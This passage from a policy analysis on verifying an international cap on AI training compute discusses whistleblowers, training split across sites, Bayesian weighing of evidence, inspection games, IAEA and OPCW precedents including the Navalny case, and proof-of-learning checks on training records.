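Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready to use. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Financial rewards can help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information and awarded $83 million to three people in one case against Merrill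 Lynch. But rewards also attract people who guess or lie, and an engineer in State A may face prison for talking to a foreign government.

The accuser can test a tip against other evidence. If a technician says that Model M was trained in a certain hall from March to June, archived images should show the building finished by March, and it should have enough cooling for the number of chips. A match would make the story more credible, although someone could have invented it from the same public images.

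Intelligence agencies may intercept messages about the run or recruit somebody inside the company. Baker and colleagues note that this doesn't require the other state's permission, but that third parties find the results hard to verify. As in the North Korean case, intelligence would be most useful for deciding where to look.

### Training at several sites

A developer could avoid using a 160-megawatt site by spreading the run over smaller ones. Each site would train its own copy of the model for a while, then exchange its changes with the others over the internet. Rahman simulated this for sites with no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, the largest cluster that the strictest proposed agreement would leave unregistered. In the simulation, reaching 10^26 FLOP in about two years took 4,706 sites with ordinary 100-megabit connections and $3.8 billion of hardware. Parshall used a modified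 version of the simulator with connections ten times faster and found that 298 sites would be enough.

These simulations go well beyond the published record. The largest run Rahman found that used this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/830 of the estimate for Model M. Model M's size also makes very small sites difficult to use. In Rahman's simulations, 16 H100s have enough memory to train a copy of a model with 91 billion parameters. At the same ratio, a model with 500 billion parameters would need about 90 H100s at each site, unless the developer also split each copy between sites, which makes training less efficient.

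Four 40-megawatt sites are a more realistic possibility. Rahman cites Sevilla and Troynikov's finding that a developer could link even 23 large data centres, using 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Satellites could find each of the four sites, but none would look large enough to have trained Model M in 100 days, so an accuser searching for one huge building would dismiss them all.

If the developer did use hundreds of tiny sites, a challenge inspection would be the wrong way to find them. Parshall calculates that about 1,200 random inspections a year for two years would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 298 sites, assuming inspectors never missed a site at a location they inspected. A government could carry out that many inspections on its own territory (US workplace safety officials make about 30,000 a year), but it would be very unlikely to let a rival do so.

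### Foreign clouds, shared buildings and finished runs

If the developer rented computers abroad, the evidence leads to a country that may not have known what the developer was doing. This could well happen with Chinese developers. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A count of the Nvidia chips inside China would therefore miss some of the chips those companies can use. The accuser would need the foreign cloud provider's billing and usage records, and the host country might not belong to the agreement.

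In a shared building, inspectors might see the work of tenants who have nothing to do with Model M. Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use, and its entry for Google's Omaha site marks Google DeepMind's use as "speculative". Epoch AI also counts buildings with a common operator or hardware owner as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. If an agreement used that definition, a request to inspect one site could expose a whole industrial district to inspection. A narrower request would name the hall or the tenant, but outsiders will seldom know enough to do so.

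Model M's training run ended before the model was released, so the same chips may now be serving customers or training something else, or the owner may have replaced them. Current images and power readings would then be weak evidence about the earlier run. Old satellite images are easier to obtain than new ones and can show whether a building had its roof and cooling equipment during the months of the run. Billing records and contracts also survive unless someone deletes them. Inspectors would have to determine whether the data centre itself still holds any trace of the run.

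### What the request should name

The accuser should name a single site only if something connects the developer to it, such as a contract, a credible witness or the developer's own announcement. The site's size alone isn't enough, since innocent companies also own large data centres. Under rules that require a precise location, like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accuser without such evidence would have to guess.

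Allowing several sites in one request would make sense when the evidence suggests that the developer split the training run between sites, or when the developer is known to have rented two data centres and either could have handled the whole run. But a state could abuse this by listing every big data centre its rival has. Drafters could limit a request to perhaps three sites and require separate evidence connecting the developer to each.

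For Model M, requesting the developer's records is probably the best first step, because the accuser can identify the developer with fair confidence but can hardly identify the building. Purchase records, cloud bills and cluster job schedules would show which computers the developer used, including any abroad. A records request would also expose fewer of other tenants' secrets than a search of the building they share.

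The developer could falsify or destroy the records once it knew that inspectors wanted them. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring developers and cloud providers to keep records of large jobs for several years and hand them over within days of a request. Inspectors could compare the developer's records with those of the cloud provider and the electricity company, since it would be harder to falsify all three consistently. The request for records should also give inspectors the right to enter whichever site the records identify, so that the accuser doesn't have to make a second request and give the developer more time. If the developer refused to hand over the records, or the records had gaps in the relevant months, the accuser could fall back on its shortlist of sites.

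## How weak indicators combine, and how strong a case should be

A doubtful compute estimate, some power records and a technician's tip might together justify inspecting a data centre, even if none would alone. But they might be little more than the same evidence counted three times. Analysts can use probability theory to distinguish these cases if they know how often each kind of evidence is misleading. Nobody yet knows this for model forensics, so the rates in the following examples are invented.

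### Why most flagged models may be innocent

Suppose developers release 200 large models a year and two of them break the cap. A forensic test catches 80 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant models. In an average year it flags 1.6 violators and 9.9 compliant models, so only about 14 percent of the flagged models (1.6 out of 11.5) broke the cap.

The test correctly clears 95 percent of compliant models, and an accuser could truthfully say so. But the base rate, the share of violators before any test, is only one percent here. There are 99 compliant models for every violator, so a 5 percent error rate produces about five false flags per violator.

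Reducing false flags would help far more than catching more violators. If the test caught every violator, 17 percent of flagged models would be in violation. If it still caught 80 percent but wrongly flagged only one percent of compliant models, that share would be 45 percent.

The base rate matters just as much. If ten of the 200 models were violators, 46 percent of the models flagged by the original test would be violators. An accuser will therefore want to compare Model M only with models whose developers had enough chips to break the cap, while State A will want to count every small model too. The accuser has the better argument, but nobody would know the base rate in an agreement's first years. Successful deterrence would also lower the base rate, making each accusation less believable. If one of the original two violators decided to comply, only 7 percent of flagged models would be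 violators.

The earlier calculation for Model M, which gave a 90 percent chance of a breach with an error factor of 3, included no base rate. It treated a run well below the cap as no more likely beforehand than one well above it. If most developers stay below the cap, the true chance is lower.

### Adding power data and a whistleblower

Further evidence is easier to add using odds. Two violators against 198 compliant models are odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. For the forensic test, it is 80 percent divided by 5 percent, or 16. Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio:

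new odds = 1/99 × 16 ≈ 0.16

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds) ≈ 14%

Suppose that power records also look suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and that an employee reports an undeclared run, with a ratio of 5. If all three pieces of evidence are independent, the accuser can multiply all the ratios:

| Evidence against the developer | Odds of a violation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01 | 1% |
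| Forensic flag | 0.16 | 14% |
| Flag and power data | 0.65 | 39% |
| Flag, power data and whistleblower | 3.23 | 76% |
| The same, if the power data add nothing new | 0.81 | 45% |

The whistleblower's report alone would have raised the probability to only about 5 percent. It makes a large difference when added last because the other evidence has already brought the odds close to even.

### When two indicators count as one

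The last two rows of the table describe the same evidence but differ in whether the power data are independent of the forensic flag. Independence here means that a false flag does not make suspicious power data more likely.

Suspicious power records could easily be weaker evidence against developers that the forensic test has already flagged. Suppose the records look suspicious for 80 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant developers, a likelihood ratio of 4. The forensic test tends to flag compliant developers whose methods are unusually good. Their good models attract customers, and serving those customers takes a lot of electricity. If 80 percent of the wrongly flagged developers also have suspicious power records, the records no longer distinguish them from violators. The ratio falls to 1, and the final probability of a violation is 45 percent. If 40 percent of them have suspicious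 records, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 62 percent.

Shared assumptions have the same effect. To convert megawatts into FLOP, analysts have to assume how long the run lasted. If they choose a length that fits the forensic estimate, the two figures will agree whether or not the estimate is right. Shared sources are harder to spot. Two intelligence services may report the same undeclared run because the same engineer spoke to both. An employee who reports the run may have read the published analysis and mistaken an ordinary computing job for the run it describes.

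An accuser can also make a case look stronger by leaving out tests that found nothing. If analysts run ten independent tests on a compliant model, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will flag it. The accuser should therefore have to report every test. In the example, normal power records would have a ratio of 0.25 (20 percent divided by 80 percent) and would lower the probability from 45 percent to 17 percent, even with the forensic flag and the whistleblower.

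### When the probability is high enough

Whether 45 percent is enough depends on the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the probability of a violation, B the net benefit of inspecting a violator and K the net cost of inspecting an innocent party. An inspection is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

pB > (1 − p)K

which rearranges to

p > K/(K + B)

If the benefit of catching a violator is four times the harm of a mistaken inspection, an inspection is justified when the probability of a violation is above 1/5, or 20 percent. The forensic flag alone, at 14 percent, would not justify an inspection, but the flag and the whistleblower's report together would.

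| Circumstances | K | B | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Half the benefit is gone because records have disappeared | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| The visit would expose an innocent developer's secrets | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Exposing a violator's secrets counts as a cost too | 4 | 1 | 80% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, the decision depends on whether the power data add any information, since the probability is 76 percent if they do and 45 percent if they don't. A violator's data centre may also hold secrets that other governments don't want spread, such as the weights of a dangerous model, so the last row may be less generous to violators than it seems.

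As evidence decays, the threshold for inspecting rises, which is a reason to act early. In the case at 45 percent, with K at 1 and B at 4, inspecting now is worth 1.25 on average (0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 1). If waiting two months would settle the question for certain but cut B to 2, waiting would be worth only 0.9 (0.45 × 2), so the treaty body should inspect now. At 25 percent, inspecting now would be worth 0.25 and waiting 0.5, so it should wait.

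The rule must also account for the site. If the probability of a violation is 76 percent but the run was equally likely to have taken place at any of three data centres, the probability that a violation occurred at a given one is about 25 percent, just above the 20 percent threshold. If the overall probability were 45 percent, the figure for each site would be 15 percent, which is too low.

Less intrusive steps have lower thresholds. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with clarification, then moving to focused investigation, and then to temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. If the harm from asking State A for an explanation when it is innocent is a tenth of the benefit when it has committed a violation, the threshold is a 9 percent probability of violation, and the forensic flag is enough to justify asking.

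### How the IAEA combines its sources

The IAEA has to combine evidence of very uneven quality when it assesses a whole country. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three kinds of information: what the state reports, what the agency's own work finds, and everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments. The first two make up the great majority. States submit about 700,000 entries on nuclear material each year, while information from third parties is a very small part of all the information the agency receives.

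Staff check each item against others before relying on it. For example, they compare a state's reported stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because the machines there may use the metal as shielding. If an environmental sample doesn't fit the declared activities, they look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, and follow up with the state where appropriate. They are in effect checking how easily an innocent state could have produced the same evidence, which helps determine the likelihood ratio.

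The agency calls its approach the state-level concept because it considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Six factors particular to each state, including its technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors, can affect how the agency plans its work there. These factors partly serve as a base rate, though the agency presents them as facts, not as a measure of suspicion. Teams with different skills prepare the evaluation, according to UNIDIR, and the final step appears to be expert judgement rather than a formula.

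Critics object mainly to the use of intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that Russia in particular has asked since 2012 whether using it makes the system biased and subjective. In a statement circulated by the IAEA, Iran insisted on "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources". That standard would be unworkable, because an accused state can make any source controversial by disputing it.

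Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, interviewed Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, who complained that governments often supply intelligence on condition that the agency neither names them nor shows the material to the accused state. Rauf thinks the agency may ask questions based on such material but needs additional evidence to go further. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether reports are independent, since a state that doesn't know the sources can't point out that two reports came from the same defector. An AI inspection agency could let a few cleared staff see the sources and check that they are independent.

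The opposite complaint is that the agency is too cautious. In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, accused it of ignoring Israeli evidence about Iran. Amano replied, according to *Russia in Global Affairs*, that the agency took no information at face value and assessed it all together. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says that the agency's evaluation of all its information in 2018 and 2019 did lead to questions for Iran. But the agency's comprehensive report on Iran's breaches came only in May 2025. Evidence about a training run would be nearly useless if it took six years to assess.

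### What a violator does about a known trigger

The calculations so far assume that violators do nothing to avoid detection. Game theorists use models called inspection games to study what happens when they do. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games* that these are games because the inspected party can manipulate the data and the inspector's resources are limited.

In the simplest version, the inspector and the developer choose at the same time. If the inspector always inspected, the developer would never cheat and the visits would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the developer would always cheat, so the stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The developer cheats just often enough to make inspection barely worthwhile, which is the same K/(K + B) as before. With K at 1 and B at 4, it cheats 20 percent of the time. If mistaken inspections do four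 times as much harm, raising K to 4, it cheats half the time, because it knows the inspector will be more reluctant to come.

The inspector can do better by announcing a plan and keeping to it. For example, a developer who gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught will comply whenever the chance of being caught exceeds 20 percent. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that when an inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. Under a yearly quota, then, an inspector that used its last inspection in June would leave the other side free to cheat until January. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) also expect legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions when false alarms are possible.

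The commitment to inspect is hard to keep because an inspector whose plan works will nearly always find nothing, and will be tempted to skip inspections to save money and avoid diplomatic trouble. However, repeated inspections can make detection likely even when each one has a small chance of success. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a firm's 20 controls and spots 80 percent of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three.

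A published trigger based on forensic evidence is easier to evade than a random inspection schedule. If an agreement allowed an inspection whenever a model failed a certain test, a developer could run the test before release and alter the model until it passed. Suppose that 1 percent of models violated the agreement and that, after such alterations, the test caught only 20 percent of them. Compliant developers would not have altered their models, and the test might still wrongly flag 5 percent of those. Only about 4 percent of flagged models would then be violators, and inspectors would spend almost all their time on compliant developers.

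A violator could also keep its model private. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator chooses the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a set of checks is roughly as good as its weakest one. Better forensics would therefore do little to stop a developer who never publishes the weights. This is a good reason to combine evidence-triggered inspections with random ones, which a developer can't avoid by tuning its model.

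Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this kind of analysis to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival never answers and 1.0 from an open race, which is what follows if the rival finds out in time. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of a secret advance is then

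0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in the example.

The monitoring required also grows during the pause, because chips keep accumulating and a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one that cheats after two years needs under six. In Gan's main example, the pause is meant to last 36 months, but the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would still be worthwhile at month 31.8, and from then on the pause would end before a follower that cheated could catch up. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are illustrations,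 not forecasts. Gan also assumes that every discovery of cheating is correct. If there were false alarms, a country could comply and still find itself in a race, which would make the agreement less attractive to both countries.

### Access that reassures also exposes

K is large when inspectors would see valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit arms. Inspectors must see enough to assure their government that the other side is complying, but not so much that their government would gain by using the information to attack or outbuild the other side. In their model, some level of access would always make a deal possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value apart from compliance. No level of access satisfies both sides if every gain in assurance exposes much else of military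 value.

Their starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials treated the obstruction as strong evidence of guilt (a high likelihood ratio), even though an innocent Iraq had nearly as much reason to obstruct as a guilty one.

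The same problem shaped which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. They agreed limits on large warships, which spies and newspapers could count. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers agreed none, partly because Britain feared revealing how far its stocks had run down. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile plants "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at home. It reached a deal with the Soviet Union after proposing access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

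In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) extends the argument to a compute cap. Inspectors checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres are used for military work. Better analysis could make agreement harder, because a government could infer more secrets from the same records. A state that foresees this will offer less access, so its rival will have more doubt about its compliance and demand more access.

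Coe and Vaynman themselves suggest a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying, though both sides would have to trust it and it would have to keep out spies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union shared even the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that secrecy concerns about AI could become similarly manageable, but only after researchers develop secure ways to inspect chips. Such tools do not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust.

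*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) rejects the diagnosis, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible because China and Russia do not want the stability that the United States wants. Coe and Vaynman would answer that motives matter little if monitoring is good enough, since even a hostile government will comply if it expects a quick response to cheating. But a government must first want a deal enough to negotiate that monitoring, and their model doesn't cover how to persuade a government that doesn't want one.

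### Who decides what is adequate

The threshold formula doesn't set the values of K and B. In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher examines why governments argue so persistently about such matters. According to Daley's summary, she argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

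Daley's example is the negotiation of a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, though neither number followed from the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a full ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but the opponents relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as enough reason to reject the ban.

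A comparison by Uppsala University (2026) offers some support for Gallagher. It scores treaties by how intensively they verify compliance, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8 and START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, 58.7. It finds that the politics of the negotiations explain the unexpected scores, including that of the Biological Weapons Convention, better than the danger of the weapons does.

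Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's mistake a symptom for the cause. In their view, domestic politics becomes an obstacle because inspections thorough enough to satisfy one side's hawks would expose too many of the other side's secrets. Both accounts could be right about a data centre. Inspectors might be able to satisfy the hawks without seeing any model weights, but if they can't, someone still has to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

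Political pressure can also work in favour of the accused. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes how governments that want an agreement have an incentive to know less about a partner's conduct. Once an AI agreement is signed, its supporters might cite every possible error in compute estimates as a reason not to look into Model M, just as its opponents could have cited those errors before signing as proof that nobody can verify it.

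Drafters could limit this by settling the standard before a case arises. The agreement could require the accuser to present at least two indicators with no common source or assumption, state the error rate of each, and disclose every test that found nothing. Governments are more likely to accept such a rule while none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. Writing a probability threshold such as 20 percent into the treaty would be a mistake, because State A could dispute the base rate forever.

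## How an accused state or developer could answer

State A would do better to explain how the developer trained Model M than to argue about base rates, because the developer knows what the analysts had to guess. If the developer says the whole run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the cap, it should have records that support this. But a rival government will want to check those records, and the developer won't want to reveal the data and methods that made the model good.

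### Clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention let a government that is suspicious of another state ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the Executive Council. If asked directly, the state must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how the information does so.

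If the government goes through the Council, the steps are:

1. The Council forwards the request to the accused state within 24 hours.
2. The accused state replies within 10 days, and the Council passes the reply to the accuser within another 24 hours.
3. If the accuser finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who study the available information and report the facts.
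4. If the accuser is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

If the doubt remains 60 days after the request reached the Council, or the accuser thinks the matter is urgent, it can ask for a special session of the Conference, where every member has a seat. Under Article VIII, a third of the members (65 of 193) must support the session.

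The accuser decides at each step whether an answer is good enough. But the experts have no right of entry, and the procedure sets no deadline for their report or for the accused state's second reply. The accused state can also ask the Council to clear up a suspicion about itself, or agree with the accuser on a visit.

None of this is a precondition for a challenge inspection, so an accuser could send its questions and its inspection request on the same day.

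### The questions to Russia about Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him, and two days later he was transferred to a Berlin hospital. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that German experts concluded he had been exposed to a Novichok nerve agent, and that the OPCW's laboratory and others in France and Sweden confirmed this.

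On 5 October 2021, 45 governments asked Russia under paragraph 2 what it had done about the poisoning, what its investigations had concluded, what it planned to do next, and the status of its cooperation with the OPCW. Russia had asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit but had not accepted its terms. Meier and Kelle (2021) noted that the governments framed the poisoning as a possible failure to enforce the chemical weapons ban at home. Russia could have answered the questions without admitting that its own agents were responsible.

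Russia replied two days later with 235 pages of official correspondence, news articles and questions that a far-right German party had asked in parliament. It also sent questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, asking for the nerve agent's formula and about the role of one of Navalny's colleagues.

Germany, Britain, France and Sweden answered Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning on time, but gave little information. Germany said it had already provided "fully sufficient information" about the chemical, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). Britain pointed out that Russia had had full access to the patient and could have taken samples itself. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021) called the replies "bereft of substance". It also said that the OPCW had removed the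 formula from its published report at Germany's insistence, and that the doctors in Omsk had found no poison.

Bulgaria's *Joint Statement* (2021) records that the 45 governments repeated their questions on 5 November. At the end of that month, the United Kingdom (2021) said that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". Both sides had met the 10-day deadline, but the procedure achieved little else. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) was still asking for a credible Russian response more than four years later.

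By then there was a second case. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. On 5 March 2026 they made a request through the Council under paragraph 4. Russia replied on 13 March (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). Its ambassador publicly suggested that somebody in the West had added the toxin, and complained that the accusers had not explained how they obtained the samples (TASS, *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*).

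The Council decided to keep the matter open, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). France wrote again on 4 May, 60 days after the request. Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026) quotes Russia's ambassador as saying in February that his country was always ready for a "substantive expert discussion". But it appears that no group of experts met and no special session followed. In July the European Union sanctioned six Russians over the poison, according to Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026). The sanctions didn't require a finding under Article IX.

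Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, may be an unusually hard case. But Sudan answered a paragraph 4 request from Mauritania, Chad and Benin in 2025, and the matter was still open in March 2026. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Rampling pressed Sudan that month to release the findings of its own investigation.

An accuser in the Model M dispute could avoid Russia's best procedural complaints. Russia could say that its accusers held the samples and were hiding the formula, whereas State A's own developer published Model M. Anyone can confirm that the analysts studied the published file by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. If the weights had been stolen or leaked, State A could reasonably ask who had handled them before they reached the analysts.

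### Innocent explanations for Model M

Some explanations deny that the training exceeded the cap, and others accept the analysts' figure but deny that State A had to declare the run. State A should have to choose between these two kinds of explanation at the start. If it attributes the model's capabilities to efficient training methods in the first week and to an old foreign model in the third, other governments will have reason to doubt both explanations.

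The most likely innocent explanation is that the developer trains more efficiently than the analysts assumed. Training the model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26 would require methods about 4.4 times as efficient as those used for the comparison models. That is ten months of progress at the faster published rate and over two years at the slower one. The developer could support this explanation with the log of the training run, which would show the number of tokens, the loss at intervals, and the chips and hours used. Inspectors could compare the chip-hours with cloud and electricity bills without learning anything about the method.

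The developer could also demonstrate its method by training two small models, one the ordinary way and one with the method, on a sealed computer that both sides trusted. Outside experts would see only the compute and the loss. This would be decent evidence that the method works. However, it might understate how much the method helped an honest developer, because many improvements help more in larger runs, and it wouldn't show how long Model M itself had trained.

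If the explanation is distillation, the developer should have the text that the teacher model produced and logs of when it was produced. If the teacher belongs to another company, bills would show how many tokens the developer bought. If it is a secret model inside the same company, inspectors could pick random passages from the training text and have the teacher score how probable each one is, on a sealed machine that releases only the scores. Passages the teacher produced should score unusually high compared with similar text from elsewhere. This check has not been tested in any dispute. State A would also have to account for the teacher's training, so an honest answer about Model M could expose an undeclared training run.

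Continued training of an older model is a different case, because the analysts may be right about the compute even if there was no breach. Suppose the developer used 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model before the agreement took effect and 8 × 10^25 afterwards. The total is 4 × 10^26, but State A has not breached the agreement if the cap applies only to later training. If the older model is public, anyone can run a lineage test on the two models. If it isn't, a sealed machine could compare its weights with Model M's and release only a similarity score.

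The developer would also have to show that the older model predates the agreement. File dates are easy to change, so it should have lodged a hash of the weights with an independent party before the agreement took effect. Even then, descent from the older model doesn't show how much training came afterwards, so the developer would still have to prove the 8 × 10^25 figure.

Analysts could also have misread the architecture, even though Model M is dense. Developers can train a small model first, enlarge it by adding layers or widening them, and then carry on. Suppose Model M had 100 billion parameters for its first 100 trillion tokens and 500 billion for the last 10 trillion:

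6 × 10^11 × 10^14 + 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer says it began training with a smaller model of 10^11 parameters and enlarged it partway through. An analyst who correctly inferred 110 trillion training tokens but used the final model size for all of them would overestimate the training compute, at 3.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer could support its account with the configuration files and the versions of the model saved just before and after the enlargement. Inspectors would then repeat the enlargement, which takes very little compute, and a few training steps on either side of it.

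A training run that another state declared should be the easiest explanation to check. If the developer rented chips in State B, the treaty body can look up State B's declaration and ask the cloud provider to confirm the customer and the dates. The accuser needs to be told only that the declaration exists and covers Model M. Declarations would be more useful if they included a hash of the finished weights, but any later fine-tuning changes the hash, so the developer would have to account for that fine-tuning separately. If State B had declared much less compute than the analysts estimated, the analysts would have to ask State B about the difference.

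### Re-running parts of the training

All of these explanations except a declaration elsewhere depend on the developer's records being true and complete. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check whether such records are true. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded training, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended the idea and used the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that proves what data produced a model.

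The developer has to commit to its records in advance, because otherwise it could fabricate a convincing history after the accusation. It can commit by depositing a hash of each checkpoint and each batch of data during training. The hashes reveal practically nothing about large, unpredictable files, but if the developer later substitutes a different file, its hash won't match. After an accusation, the developer produces only the records that inspectors choose. Rerunning that part of the training on a sealed computer could show inspectors whether the checkpoints match without showing them the weights or the text.

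The cost of storing Model M's checkpoints looks manageable. A checkpoint that allows training to resume must include both the weights and the optimizer's state, which is the set of running averages that guide each adjustment. With a common optimizer, that comes to about 14 bytes per weight, or 7 terabytes per checkpoint. A thousand checkpoints would fill 7 petabytes, and the hard drives to hold them would cost about $210,000 at $30 a terabyte.

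Re-running costs more. On the earlier assumptions about chips, 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 63 million H100-hours, or $126 million at two dollars an hour. Repeating ten of the thousand intervals would cost one percent of that, about $1.3 million. It would take 3,000 H100s nine days, nearly all of a 10-day reply period.

How many intervals to repeat depends on how the developer might have cheated. If it falsified 100 of the 1,000 intervals, ten random checks would catch at least one of them 65 percent of the time, and 44 checks would do so 99 percent of the time. But a developer that left three quarters of its training out of the record could place all the missing training in a single interval between two checkpoints. Ten random checks would find that interval 1 percent of the time. Inspectors should therefore also check the intervals in which the weights changed most, as Jia and colleagues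 recommended.

Researchers have found ways around these checks. Repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different weights because of rounding, so a verifier has to accept a near match. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) exploited this by altering training data until it appeared to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. These forgeries took much less computation than real training. Both the original method and this attack were tested on small image classifiers.

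Choi and colleagues tested a defence against forged training records on small language models. For a short time after training on a batch of data, a model predicts that data unusually well, so each checkpoint should do best on the batches that the record places immediately before it. This test only requires running the model over the text, which takes about a third as many operations per token as training. They also had the developer commit to the random number that generates the starting weights. Without that step, the developer could start the record with weights it had already trained in secret, and the rest of the record would pass the tests. Their tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. It is unknown whether they would catch a government's best forgers, on a model thousands of times larger. Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems still includes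 guarding against code and data designed to fool partial re-running, and building the small computing clusters that both sides could trust.

A truthful record of one training run also doesn't prove that there were no others. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that the chips' built-in software occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each saved copy to the record of a permitted run. A copy with no matching record would suggest hidden training.

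Shavit presents this as an outline with unsolved problems. The logs would cover only the past few months, and manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the scheme requires. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that could work with existing chips. Power meters and other sensors would indicate roughly how much computing a data centre had done, and inspectors would check whether the declared jobs added up to that amount. Neither system could help State A with Model M if nobody had installed it before the run.

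### Whether the accuser must reveal its method

State A can't refute an estimate if it doesn't know how the analysts made it. In the Navalny case, Germany may have had a good reason to withhold the nerve agent's formula, since publishing it could help a poisoner, but this let Russia talk about the missing formula instead of the four questions it hadn't answered. Publishing the details of a compute estimate wouldn't create that kind of danger.

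Keeping the test secret would make it harder for developers to tune their next models to pass, but only for a while, because an accuser that keeps using the same test will gradually reveal what the test responds to. The accuser should have to disclose the test's code, comparison models and error rate, at least to experts whom the treaty body appoints and State A can question. If the accuser keeps part of the analysis secret, the treaty body should ignore that part when judging State A's answer.

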